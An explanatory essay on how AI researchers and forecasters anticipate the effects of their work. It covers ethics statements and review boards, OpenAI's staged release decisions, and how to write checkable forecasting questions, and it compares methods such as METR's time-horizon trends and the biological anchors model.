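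ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for conferences on language technology, expects authors to fill in a checklist and discuss the positive or negative impacts of their work. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analyzed the 3,124 checklists from one such conference, EMNLP 2025, and found that authors complied with the questions on reproducibility more often than with those on ethics and societal impact. The analysts argue that authors skip the part on future uses because the form gives them no incentive to reflect on it. In the smaller field of AI music, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) similarly found that few authors write ethics statements and that many of those who do fail to engage with the implications of their work.

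Hullman suggests moving the discussion of possible effects into the related-work section. Authors would cite what critics and social scientists have already written about similar technology, and add their own thoughts only where that literature has a gap. This suits technical researchers' skills. A reader replied that authors required to cite something would all copy the same citation to a well-known critical paper, whether or not the paper was any good. The reader also proposed having a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the impact statement, to see whether it makes any difference a year later. This would be feasible, since NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, but it's hard to say what to measure.

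### Reviewing a project early enough to change it

For *That's important, but...* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers from different areas of computer science, who generally saw anticipating unintended consequences as important but rarely did it. The main obstacles were the lack of a formal process and an academic culture that rewards fast publication. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers usually think about bad outcomes in hindsight, for example once a conference demands a statement, when it is too late to change course. By then, they have usually collected the data and run the experiments.

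Reviewers' objections rarely change the research at that stage. ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference, lets reviewers flag a paper for ethics review and publishes all submissions and reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of those papers and confirmed 446 by reading each alongside the original.

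In 217 of the 446 cases, the authors changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed the wording. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17%, for instance by removing identifying details from data or adding a safety evaluation. The team also read 25 complete review histories and found that some authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected.

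The 17% could be too low, because the sample leaves out authors who abandoned a project over a flag. It could also be too high, because papers change between submissions anyway and some of the 76 might have changed without the flag. The team had no comparison group of unflagged papers.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which required applicants to one of the university's AI grant programmes to write a short statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from departments across the campus responded, sometimes over several rounds, and the researchers got no money until they had finished the process.

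The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. In surveys and interviews afterwards, 58% of the researchers said that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. The 58% is probably too high, because the researchers were describing their own behaviour to the team that ran the panel. It also can't be compared directly with the 17% from ICLR, which came from reading the papers. Still, applicants who haven't collected any data yet can change their plans easily, so there is good reason to expect earlier review to have more effect.

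### Two attempts by OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, lists the misuses the company feared: fake news, impersonation in emails, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it and its partners looked for signs of harm. It released the full model that November, having found minimal evidence of misuse.

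That result has at least three possible explanations. The fears may have been exaggerated, the delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be useful to propagandists. The second explanation is somewhat doubtful because in August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest model, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size.

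OpenAI's later models provide a better test of the list. In a 2022 post on lessons from deploying GPT-3, the company wrote that its early risk assessments had emphasized political influence operations and given much less attention to some of the misuse it then encountered, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five influence operations, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience from using its models. The 2019 list therefore included a real misuse about five years before OpenAI reported it, but overlooked some of the more ordinary ones.

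Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that competitors would rush their own systems and neglect safety. According to the GPT-4 system card, the company's document on the model's risks, the forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or publicized the launch more quietly than it had GPT-3's.

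OpenAI didn't delay GPT-4's release, so nobody can check the forecast about what a delay would do. The card also gives no probabilities. Competitors moved fast: Anthropic released its model Claude on the same day as GPT-4, the Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later, and Google opened Bard to the public within a week or so. But those companies were already racing, probably because of ChatGPT's success a few months earlier, so it is hard to say how much GPT-4 sped them up. The forecasters were right to concentrate on the difference that a particular decision would make. OpenAI could have scored their forecasts if it had also asked them for dates and numbers about the launch it was planning.

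### Asking a language model for harms

Several teams have tested language models on listing a project's possible effects. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023) built a tool named AHA!, which combines types of AI failure with groups of people and asks for a possible harm for each combination. They collected 4,113 harms across five imagined products, some from crowd workers and some from a language model. The two sources together gave a more varied set than either did alone.

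Zijie Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool that shows software developers news reports of related AI incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms. The 42 participants, who were building AI prototypes, were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. Neither study checked whether the listed harms later happened, so the studies support using models to add harms to a list, but not to rank them.

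A third experiment dealt more with honest reporting than with imagining possible effects. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which the organisers offered authors an assistant that compared their checklist answers with their paper and proposed improvements. Most of the authors who responded to a survey found it useful, but their most common complaints were that it was inaccurate and too strict, and the experimenters could get it to give a paper higher marks by inventing justifications. An assistant of this kind can catch a blank or careless answer, but it can't detect a use that the authors left out.

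Today's models are far stronger than those in these tests, and a team should certainly ask one for possible effects. It's probably best for the team to write its own list first, because people who start from a fluent list of twenty harms may stop looking, and the team knows things about its project that aren't in the paper.

### Rewriting a weak statement

Suppose a team has a method for copying a person's voice from a few seconds of speech. Online services can already do this, but the team's method runs on an ordinary phone without an internet connection. The hypothetical paper ends with this statement: "Our method will help people who have lost their voice to communicate naturally. As with any generative model, misuse is possible, and we encourage responsible use."

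The second sentence could appear in thousands of papers. The statement gives only one specific effect, a good one, and covers no effects beyond the first users. After working through the project properly, the same team might write the list below. The dates are rough guesses, included so that the list isn't mostly effects expected within the next year.

| Possible effect | Who feels it | When | Without this project |
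|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are losing their speech keep a version of their own voice | Patients and their families | 1–2 years | Online services offer this; the gain is privacy and lower cost |
| The copy sounds wrong for some accents | Patients with little-recorded dialects | 1–2 years | Depends on the team's own training data |
| Fraudsters phone relatives in a copied voice and ask for money | Older people especially | Under 1 year | Happens already, but an online service can block an account |
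| Spam callers sell doubtful products in a friendly local accent | Anyone with a phone | Under 1 year | Happens already; becomes cheaper |
| Someone removes the watermark that marks the audio as artificial and republishes the code | Victims of fraud | Months after release | Much less likely if the team doesn't publish the code |
| Publishers stop hiring actors for minor audiobook parts | Voice actors | 2–5 years | Likely anyway |
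| Banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity | Customers who can't easily use an app | 2–5 years | Likely anyway, perhaps a little later |
| Courts give recordings less weight, and people who receive real threats struggle to prove it | Victims of harassment | 5–15 years | Almost entirely an effect of the whole field |

The last column affects what the team should do with the list. The team can ignore the effect on courts when deciding about its own release, although a government planning for the 2030s shouldn't. Fraud is the entry most worth forecasting, because the missing online service is what the project changes. The team controls the watermark and the accents, so the useful step there is to decide whether to publish the code and to record more dialects. To make the fraud forecast checkable, the team still has to choose a country, a date and a published set of crime figures.

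## Writing questions that events can answer

The fraud forecast for the voice-copying method still needed a country, a date and a published set of crime figures before anyone could check it. Any question that events can answer needs a date, a measure (the event or quantity to look for), a source where people will look up the answer, and resolution criteria that settle doubtful cases.

Forecasts often include only some of these parts. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system "powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". That forecast has a date and a probability, but if a company had such a system and never let it try, people would argue about the word "could". A checkable version would be whether any company announces by that date that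 an AI system has trained a better model than itself without human help. Making a question checkable nearly always narrows it, as it does here, so Clark's probability for this version should be lower than 60%.

### Turning one expectation into three questions

Suppose a team has a method that detects, in the first hour of training a model, that the run will fail, so researchers can stop it and fix the problem. In its paper, the team predicts that "our method will speed up AI research", without saying whose research, how much faster, or compared with what. The team could replace that sentence with three questions.

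| Date | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | In a randomised trial with 40 outside researchers, by what percentage will the method cut the median time needed to finish an experiment? | The trial report, following a plan posted before the trial starts |
| 31 December 2029 | Will at least three of five named open-source training libraries include the method? | The libraries' official documentation |
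| 31 December 2036 | How many times faster than in 2026 will a typical AI research project be? | The median answer of nine researchers, whom an outside body appoints |

The one-year question tests whether the method works, and the three-year question tests whether people use it. Only the ten-year question is about the effect promised in the paper, and by then thousands of other projects will have affected the outcome. A large speed-up in 2036 would therefore be very weak evidence about this team's method. The trial has a control group, so it comes closest to measuring the difference the project makes.

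The most obvious existing measures don't capture what the team wants to forecast. Anthropic's staff estimated that one of its models made them about four times as productive, a figure that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says is likely overstated. The same paper cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how heavily staff use the models, but not how much sooner they finish their work.

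Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software work, is also easy to mistake for research speed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which reports interviews by Field and colleagues, quotes a participant who expected tools that would "add 5x" to their coding speed. If coding takes 40% of a project's time, coding five times faster cuts the total to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of the original, so the project goes only about 1.5 times faster.

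The three-year question looks simple, but "include" could mean several things. The team could write the resolution criteria like this:

- The five libraries are the ones on a list that the team publishes on 1 January 2027.
- A library includes the method if users can switch it on without writing new code. A rewritten version counts if the documentation credits the paper.
- If a library merges into another, the successor takes its place. A library with no release during 2029 counts as not including the method.
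- Two people outside the team check the documentation in the first week of January 2030. If they disagree, a third person decides.

The team should then look for ways the criteria could fail. It can take a method published in 2023 and resolve the same question for it as of today, which quickly turns up cases that nobody thought of. It can also watch people answer, as AI Impacts does when it tests its survey questions on volunteers who say aloud what they think each question means.

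### Yes-or-no questions, numbers and panels

A yes-or-no question is easy to score with the Brier rule, but it loses information. If the team had set a threshold of 20% for its trial, a result of 19% would count the same as no effect. It's usually better to ask for a number and a range. A forecaster might say that the time saved is equally likely to be above or below 12%, with a 10% chance that it's under 2% and a 10% chance that it's over 30%. About eight in ten such ranges should contain the true value. Yes-or-no questions work best when a decision depends on the threshold, such as when a lab would adopt the tool only if it saved at least 20% of its researchers' time.

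Outside measures, such as published statistics, are preferable where they exist, because forecasters can't influence them and anyone can look them up. Many of the most interesting effects have no such measure, so forecasters usually rely on a panel's later judgement instead. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? (2026)* used judges. Before the experiments, twelve of its coauthors estimated the chance that an AI agent would write a paper good enough to pass review by the research's original authors. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. The coauthors also forecast a lower bar, which an agent could meet by answering the research question well even if it couldn't write an acceptable paper. The second bar helps because it shows how close an agent came if it fails the first.

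A panel's verdict depends on who is on the panel, so the team should choose the members, instructions and voting rule in advance. Judges should answer separately, and none should have made a forecast on the question they are judging.

### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the first wave of LEAP, its repeated survey of experts, and described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI could handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it could write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked each panellist to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The average expert predicted 28%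 for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for the "moderate" scenario in between.

The panellists had predicted a share of votes, but when the institute published the results in November 2025, it reported them as probabilities, so experts appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can be very different, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

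Panellists with very different views could give the same answer. One might be certain that 2030 will be ambiguous, with 30% of colleagues choosing "rapid". Another might see a 30% chance of changes so dramatic that everybody chooses "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody does. Both could answer 30%, though the second could also reasonably answer 0%, the most likely result.

The published wording would have been defensible if every panellist had averaged over all the futures they thought possible, because 23% would then be the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 chooses "rapid". Nothing in the answers shows that they did this. One of the report's authors at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that predicting a panel's verdict is an established way to handle questions without an outside measure, and that it lets organisers reward accuracy. Critics continued to object,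 and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its online summary to give 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, and that respondents could not choose less. The author replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. That is fair, but the disagreement suggests that readers understood the same paragraph in very different ways. The institute could have avoided the confusion about probabilities by asking for the chance that more than half the panel would choose "rapid", which is a yes-or-no question that can be scored with an ordinary Brier score.

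### Conditional questions

Conditional forecasts can show which evidence would change people's minds. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used them this way in a pilot study published in August 2025. They questioned 10 superforecasters and 8 experts in AI forecasting, 5 of whom had a relevant degree or research experience.

The main question was about "effective compute", which combines the computing power spent on a model with improvements in algorithms. Doubling the computing power and halving the amount that algorithms need for the same result gives a fourfold increase. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a high bar because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year (an invented figure), it would have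 grown a millionfold in six years, and matching that in two years would take a thousandfold increase each year.

The date is also stricter than it looks, because the last two-year period before 2029 begins in January 2027, and a surge that started late in 2028 would probably come too late to count. Resolving the question would also take judgement, because no single benchmark can compare models of such different ability. The definition relies on a panel of experts to compare the models' economic value, but METR describes the panel as theoretical, so someone would have to convene it before anybody could score the forecasts.

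| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition moved the superforecasters a lot and the experts hardly at all. If a superforecaster's 8% is an average of 18% with the condition and some lower figure without it, the condition can have at most a 44% chance, because 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. The experts may have thought the condition likely anyway, or may have thought it made little difference. (Group medians don't have to follow this arithmetic exactly, so this is only a rough reading.)

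Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that a better-than-human score on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would tell them little, since many participants already expected it by 2027. Widely expected events therefore make poor conditions for forecasting questions. When the condition was instead that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought the acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

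METR concluded that results on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Those results wouldn't resolve the disagreement about effects, though. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and unprecedented changes in world energy use. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The written explanations suggest this was partly because experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that.

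With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, these medians are fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also summarizes them imprecisely. It says forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" under the month-long condition, which is true of the superforecasters but can't be true of the experts, who started at 20%.

Conditional forecasts also don't show what causes what. The team with the training method might forecast how fast research will be in 2036 if the libraries adopt its method, and how fast if they don't. The first forecast might be higher only because libraries adopt new methods when AI research is booming anyway. To estimate its own effect, the team should condition on something it controls, such as releasing the code in March or keeping it private. It can never score the forecast for the option it rejects.

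### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of some questions, so a large difference between versions comes from the questions, not the respondents. The biggest difference in ESPAI is between the 50% dates for automating every task (HLMI, 2042) and every occupation (full automation, 2098). These dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In the 2023 round, the dates were 2047 and 2116.

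Portfolio reports that the survey team can't fully explain the 2023 gap but thinks the different definitions and framing may contribute. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues suggest several possible causes. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other group first considered occupations one by one, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or assumed that employers had to have adopted the machines.

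No experiment has tested these explanations. AI Impacts could test the effect of considering particular jobs by asking a random half of the group the full-automation question first. Small differences in probability can also produce large differences in dates. If a forecast rises by only half a percentage point a year, lowering it by ten points delays the 50% date by 20 years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date differently, arguing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts, however, asked when machines could do the jobs and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have overlooked that instruction, but the later date still isn't a forecast of deployment. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the date when researchers expect machines to be able to do every job should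 quote 2098 too.

The extinction questions have drawn more criticism. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the AI's capabilities, or a time frame. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, declined to take part and doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer.

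AI Impacts replies that it used three versions of the question to check whether such details matter. One was about future AI advances in general, one added a limit of 100 years, and one specified that the cause was humans' inability to control AI systems. In 2023 the medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, and Grace and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance. So researchers' concern doesn't depend on one choice of words. But the median was highest for the version that named a mechanism, even though extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Naming a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, may make an outcome easier to imagine without making the probabilities more coherent.

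AI Impacts concedes part of van Erven's point. Its question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and the organisation says it isn't clear how much of the probability belongs to each. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general version in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some probably comes from people imagining different events. But a narrower spread wouldn't prove that the wording was clear. Kauk put the identical question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, probably in part because the models had learned from the same published surveys.

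The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. In a 2023 report, the Forecasting Research Institute described a group whose median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages. When the institute gave examples of low-probability events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts responds that people who mean a tiny number but feel obliged to use whole percentages would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that, as far as it knows, this effect has been seen only once, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. This is a good reply to the idea that the ESPAI figures are just rounding errors, but it doesn't settle which format is better, since the lightning example may have lowered the answers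 just as a percentage scale raises them.

A narrower question avoids some of these problems. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panellists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Deaths and damage can be counted and the date is fixed, but someone will still have to decide which disasters were "AI-driven". The question is also about a much smaller disaster than the one van Erven was arguing about.

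### When the measure disappears

Even a well-written question can become impossible to score if its source stops publishing the result it depends on. AI Digest's survey for 2025 included questions about the risk ratings that OpenAI would give its models by the end of the year. The ratings came from the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, which at the time graded models from low to critical in four categories, including persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it tracked and said it would handle that risk by other means, such as its usage policies. Forecasters could still be scored on the categories OpenAI kept, but not on persuasion, because the company no longer rated it.

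A fallback rule would have helped, but each option has a drawback. Using the last published rating rewards people who predicted no change. Cancelling the question doesn't help or hurt any one forecaster, but companies may be more likely to drop a measure when it becomes awkward for them, so the remaining questions could make the situation look better than it is. Asking independent experts to apply the old definitions allows the question to be resolved, but it costs money, and the experts may not have access to the models.

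For a one-year question, a sentence naming the fallback is probably enough. A ten-year question should have at least two unrelated sources from the start and a saved copy of each definition, because the organisation that publishes the figures may not exist in 2036. The team should also publish a sample of current projects and their durations with the question. Otherwise, the nine researchers on its 2036 panel will be comparing their own project times with their memories of 2026.

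## Choosing a method and making the first forecast

Once a question has a date and a source, the forecaster needs a way to get from today's evidence to a number. People who forecast AI mostly extend a trend, build a model of what drives progress, or pool several people's judgements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the US research organisation RAND, covers all of these and describes them as nascent. Nobody has systematically replicated the most influential models. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND's researchers then checked and revised it.)

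As RAND points out, most of these methods predict only when a capability will exist, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A team forecasting an effect will therefore usually need a trend or model to predict the capability and pooled judgement to predict how people will use it.

### Extending a trend

Extending a trend takes several past measurements and a scale on which they form a roughly straight line. The best-known example in AI is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls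 as tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard the work is, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. The agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

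Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so they form a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the original data, and both fitted worse than the exponential. METR can't usefully fit a curve that levels off, because growth hasn't slowed yet and tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings.

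The doubling time depends on which years go into the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three values, and the table uses each to project forward from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 | June 2030 |
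| Since 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | December 2027 |

The dates for a week of work are ten months apart, and the dates for a year of work are two and a half years apart. The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, about two doublings. That uncertainty stays at about two doublings for any forecast, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows the further ahead the forecast goes.

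Some of the difference comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the AI systems hadn't changed. Statistical assumptions matter less. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10–15%.

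A trend can also rise beyond what its measure can capture. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take people eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates.

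In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors complains that people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are for people new to the project.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026 on how their own staff use AI. The task length at which AI succeeded 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap was predictable, because an expert in the exact subject might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than a newcomer.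 Even a tenfold difference would leave the estimates on METR's scale at least three or four times as long.

If the 33-fold gap stays constant, it only delays the real-world effect by about five doublings, or roughly 22 months at 131 days each. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short record, and staff may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a team forecasting real use should expect it to come later than the benchmark trend implies.

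Percentages, such as the best score on a test, need a different scale because they can't go above 100%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best score rose from about 44% in 2020 to about 86% in 2024. Two more years at the same pace would give 107%.

Forecasters avoid this by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, close to the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20%, which also doubles the number of right answers. A rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20, though it is the same two percentage points as the rise from 2% to 4%. Near the top, log-odds depend mainly on how many mistakes remain, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the mistakes, adds 0.70.

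On this scale, the MMLU trend gives just over 94% for 2026, which is at least possible. But log-odds magnify the effect of luck when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a 50-question test, one more right answer raises a score from 2% to 4%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so a trend is easiest to extend while scores are in the middle.

### Building a model

A model helps when the event being forecast has never happened but depends on things that people can measure or estimate. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model that forecasts when AI will fully automate coding at a leading AI company, defined as the point at which the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

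The model uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group subtracts one and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The fraction is then 19/1, and log₂(19) is about 4.25, so uplift minus one has to double about 4.25 times. At 5 months per doubling, that takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input.

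| Present uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 |

The target matters less than the present uplift, because nobody knows the uplift well. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling, or about four months. A METR study found that AI sped up developers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4, which is probably too high.

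The doubling time also comes partly from those staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had put Anthropic ahead of its usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The formula's inputs are largely opinions, and the first survey figure is so close to 1 that a small error in it matters a lot. If the true uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of two.

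The group's full model adds feedback. AI that speeds up research makes better AI arrive sooner, so the doubling time shrinks as automation spreads. The model also allows for trends in computing power and in the number of human researchers, and for the time it takes to train a new model before a better algorithm brings any benefit. It calculates the target uplift from its other assumptions, with a median of 32. It can also estimate the date from time horizons or company revenue, and each author chooses how much weight to give each approach. Kokotajlo was struck that the three approaches gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the group admits that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

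Extra detail hasn't made the dates stable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the full model, put complete coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed less speed-up along the way. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new set of tasks. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

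The modellers adjust the model's forecasts using their own judgment, because the model may contain mistakes they haven't noticed. In August Brendan Halstead lowered its probability of automated coding from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because he thought the model's figures were too high. Eli Lifland chose later dates than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had also chosen a later date than the group's earlier model, which predicted superhuman coding in December 2028, by setting his median at 2030.

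By November, both adjustments seemed to have gone the wrong way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. This is a harder milestone than automated coding, and Lifland's previous median for it had been around 2030. They were responding mainly to a METR investigation, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

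Unknown mistakes can make a forecast date too late as easily as too early. A sensible adjustment therefore widens the range in both directions and moves the middle estimate only for a specific reason. These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so anyone who uses them to plan has to allow for laws and pauses separately.

### How the "biological anchors" forecast went wrong

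Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast is the most instructive model. Cotra combined several comparisons with biology, including one with the human brain, to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) human-level AI would need. Cotra then divided the gap between existing effective compute and that estimate by the expected growth rate, which gave a median date of around 2050.

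Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's inputs with later data. Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase, which is roughly what is needed, would take about 22 years at the first rate and under 12 at the second.

Most of the error came from Cotra's figure for algorithmic improvement, which was 30% a year when the actual rate was 200%. Her main source was a study that found the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this figure, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on general intelligence. Later research suggested that progress was faster at the frontier, where there was far more room to improve. AlexNet's task had become easy, so most of the easy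 improvements had already been made.

Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. She had tested how the date changed under different assumptions, but gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range from 30% to 200% would have shown that this input could move the date by many years.

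Much of the model held up. Progress did come mainly from more effective compute. The biological comparisons that critics had attacked turned out to matter little, since the estimate barely changes if the model keeps only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, the result was AGI in 2030.

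A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have more or less settled the answer, and that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithms, she would have changed something else until the date looked reasonable again. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, replied that only one suitable study of algorithms existed at the time, so she had little room to adjust. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040, listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So she did have some choice. Nobody can show that social pressure affected her choices, but a forecaster can guard against the problem by settling on the inputs before looking at the date.

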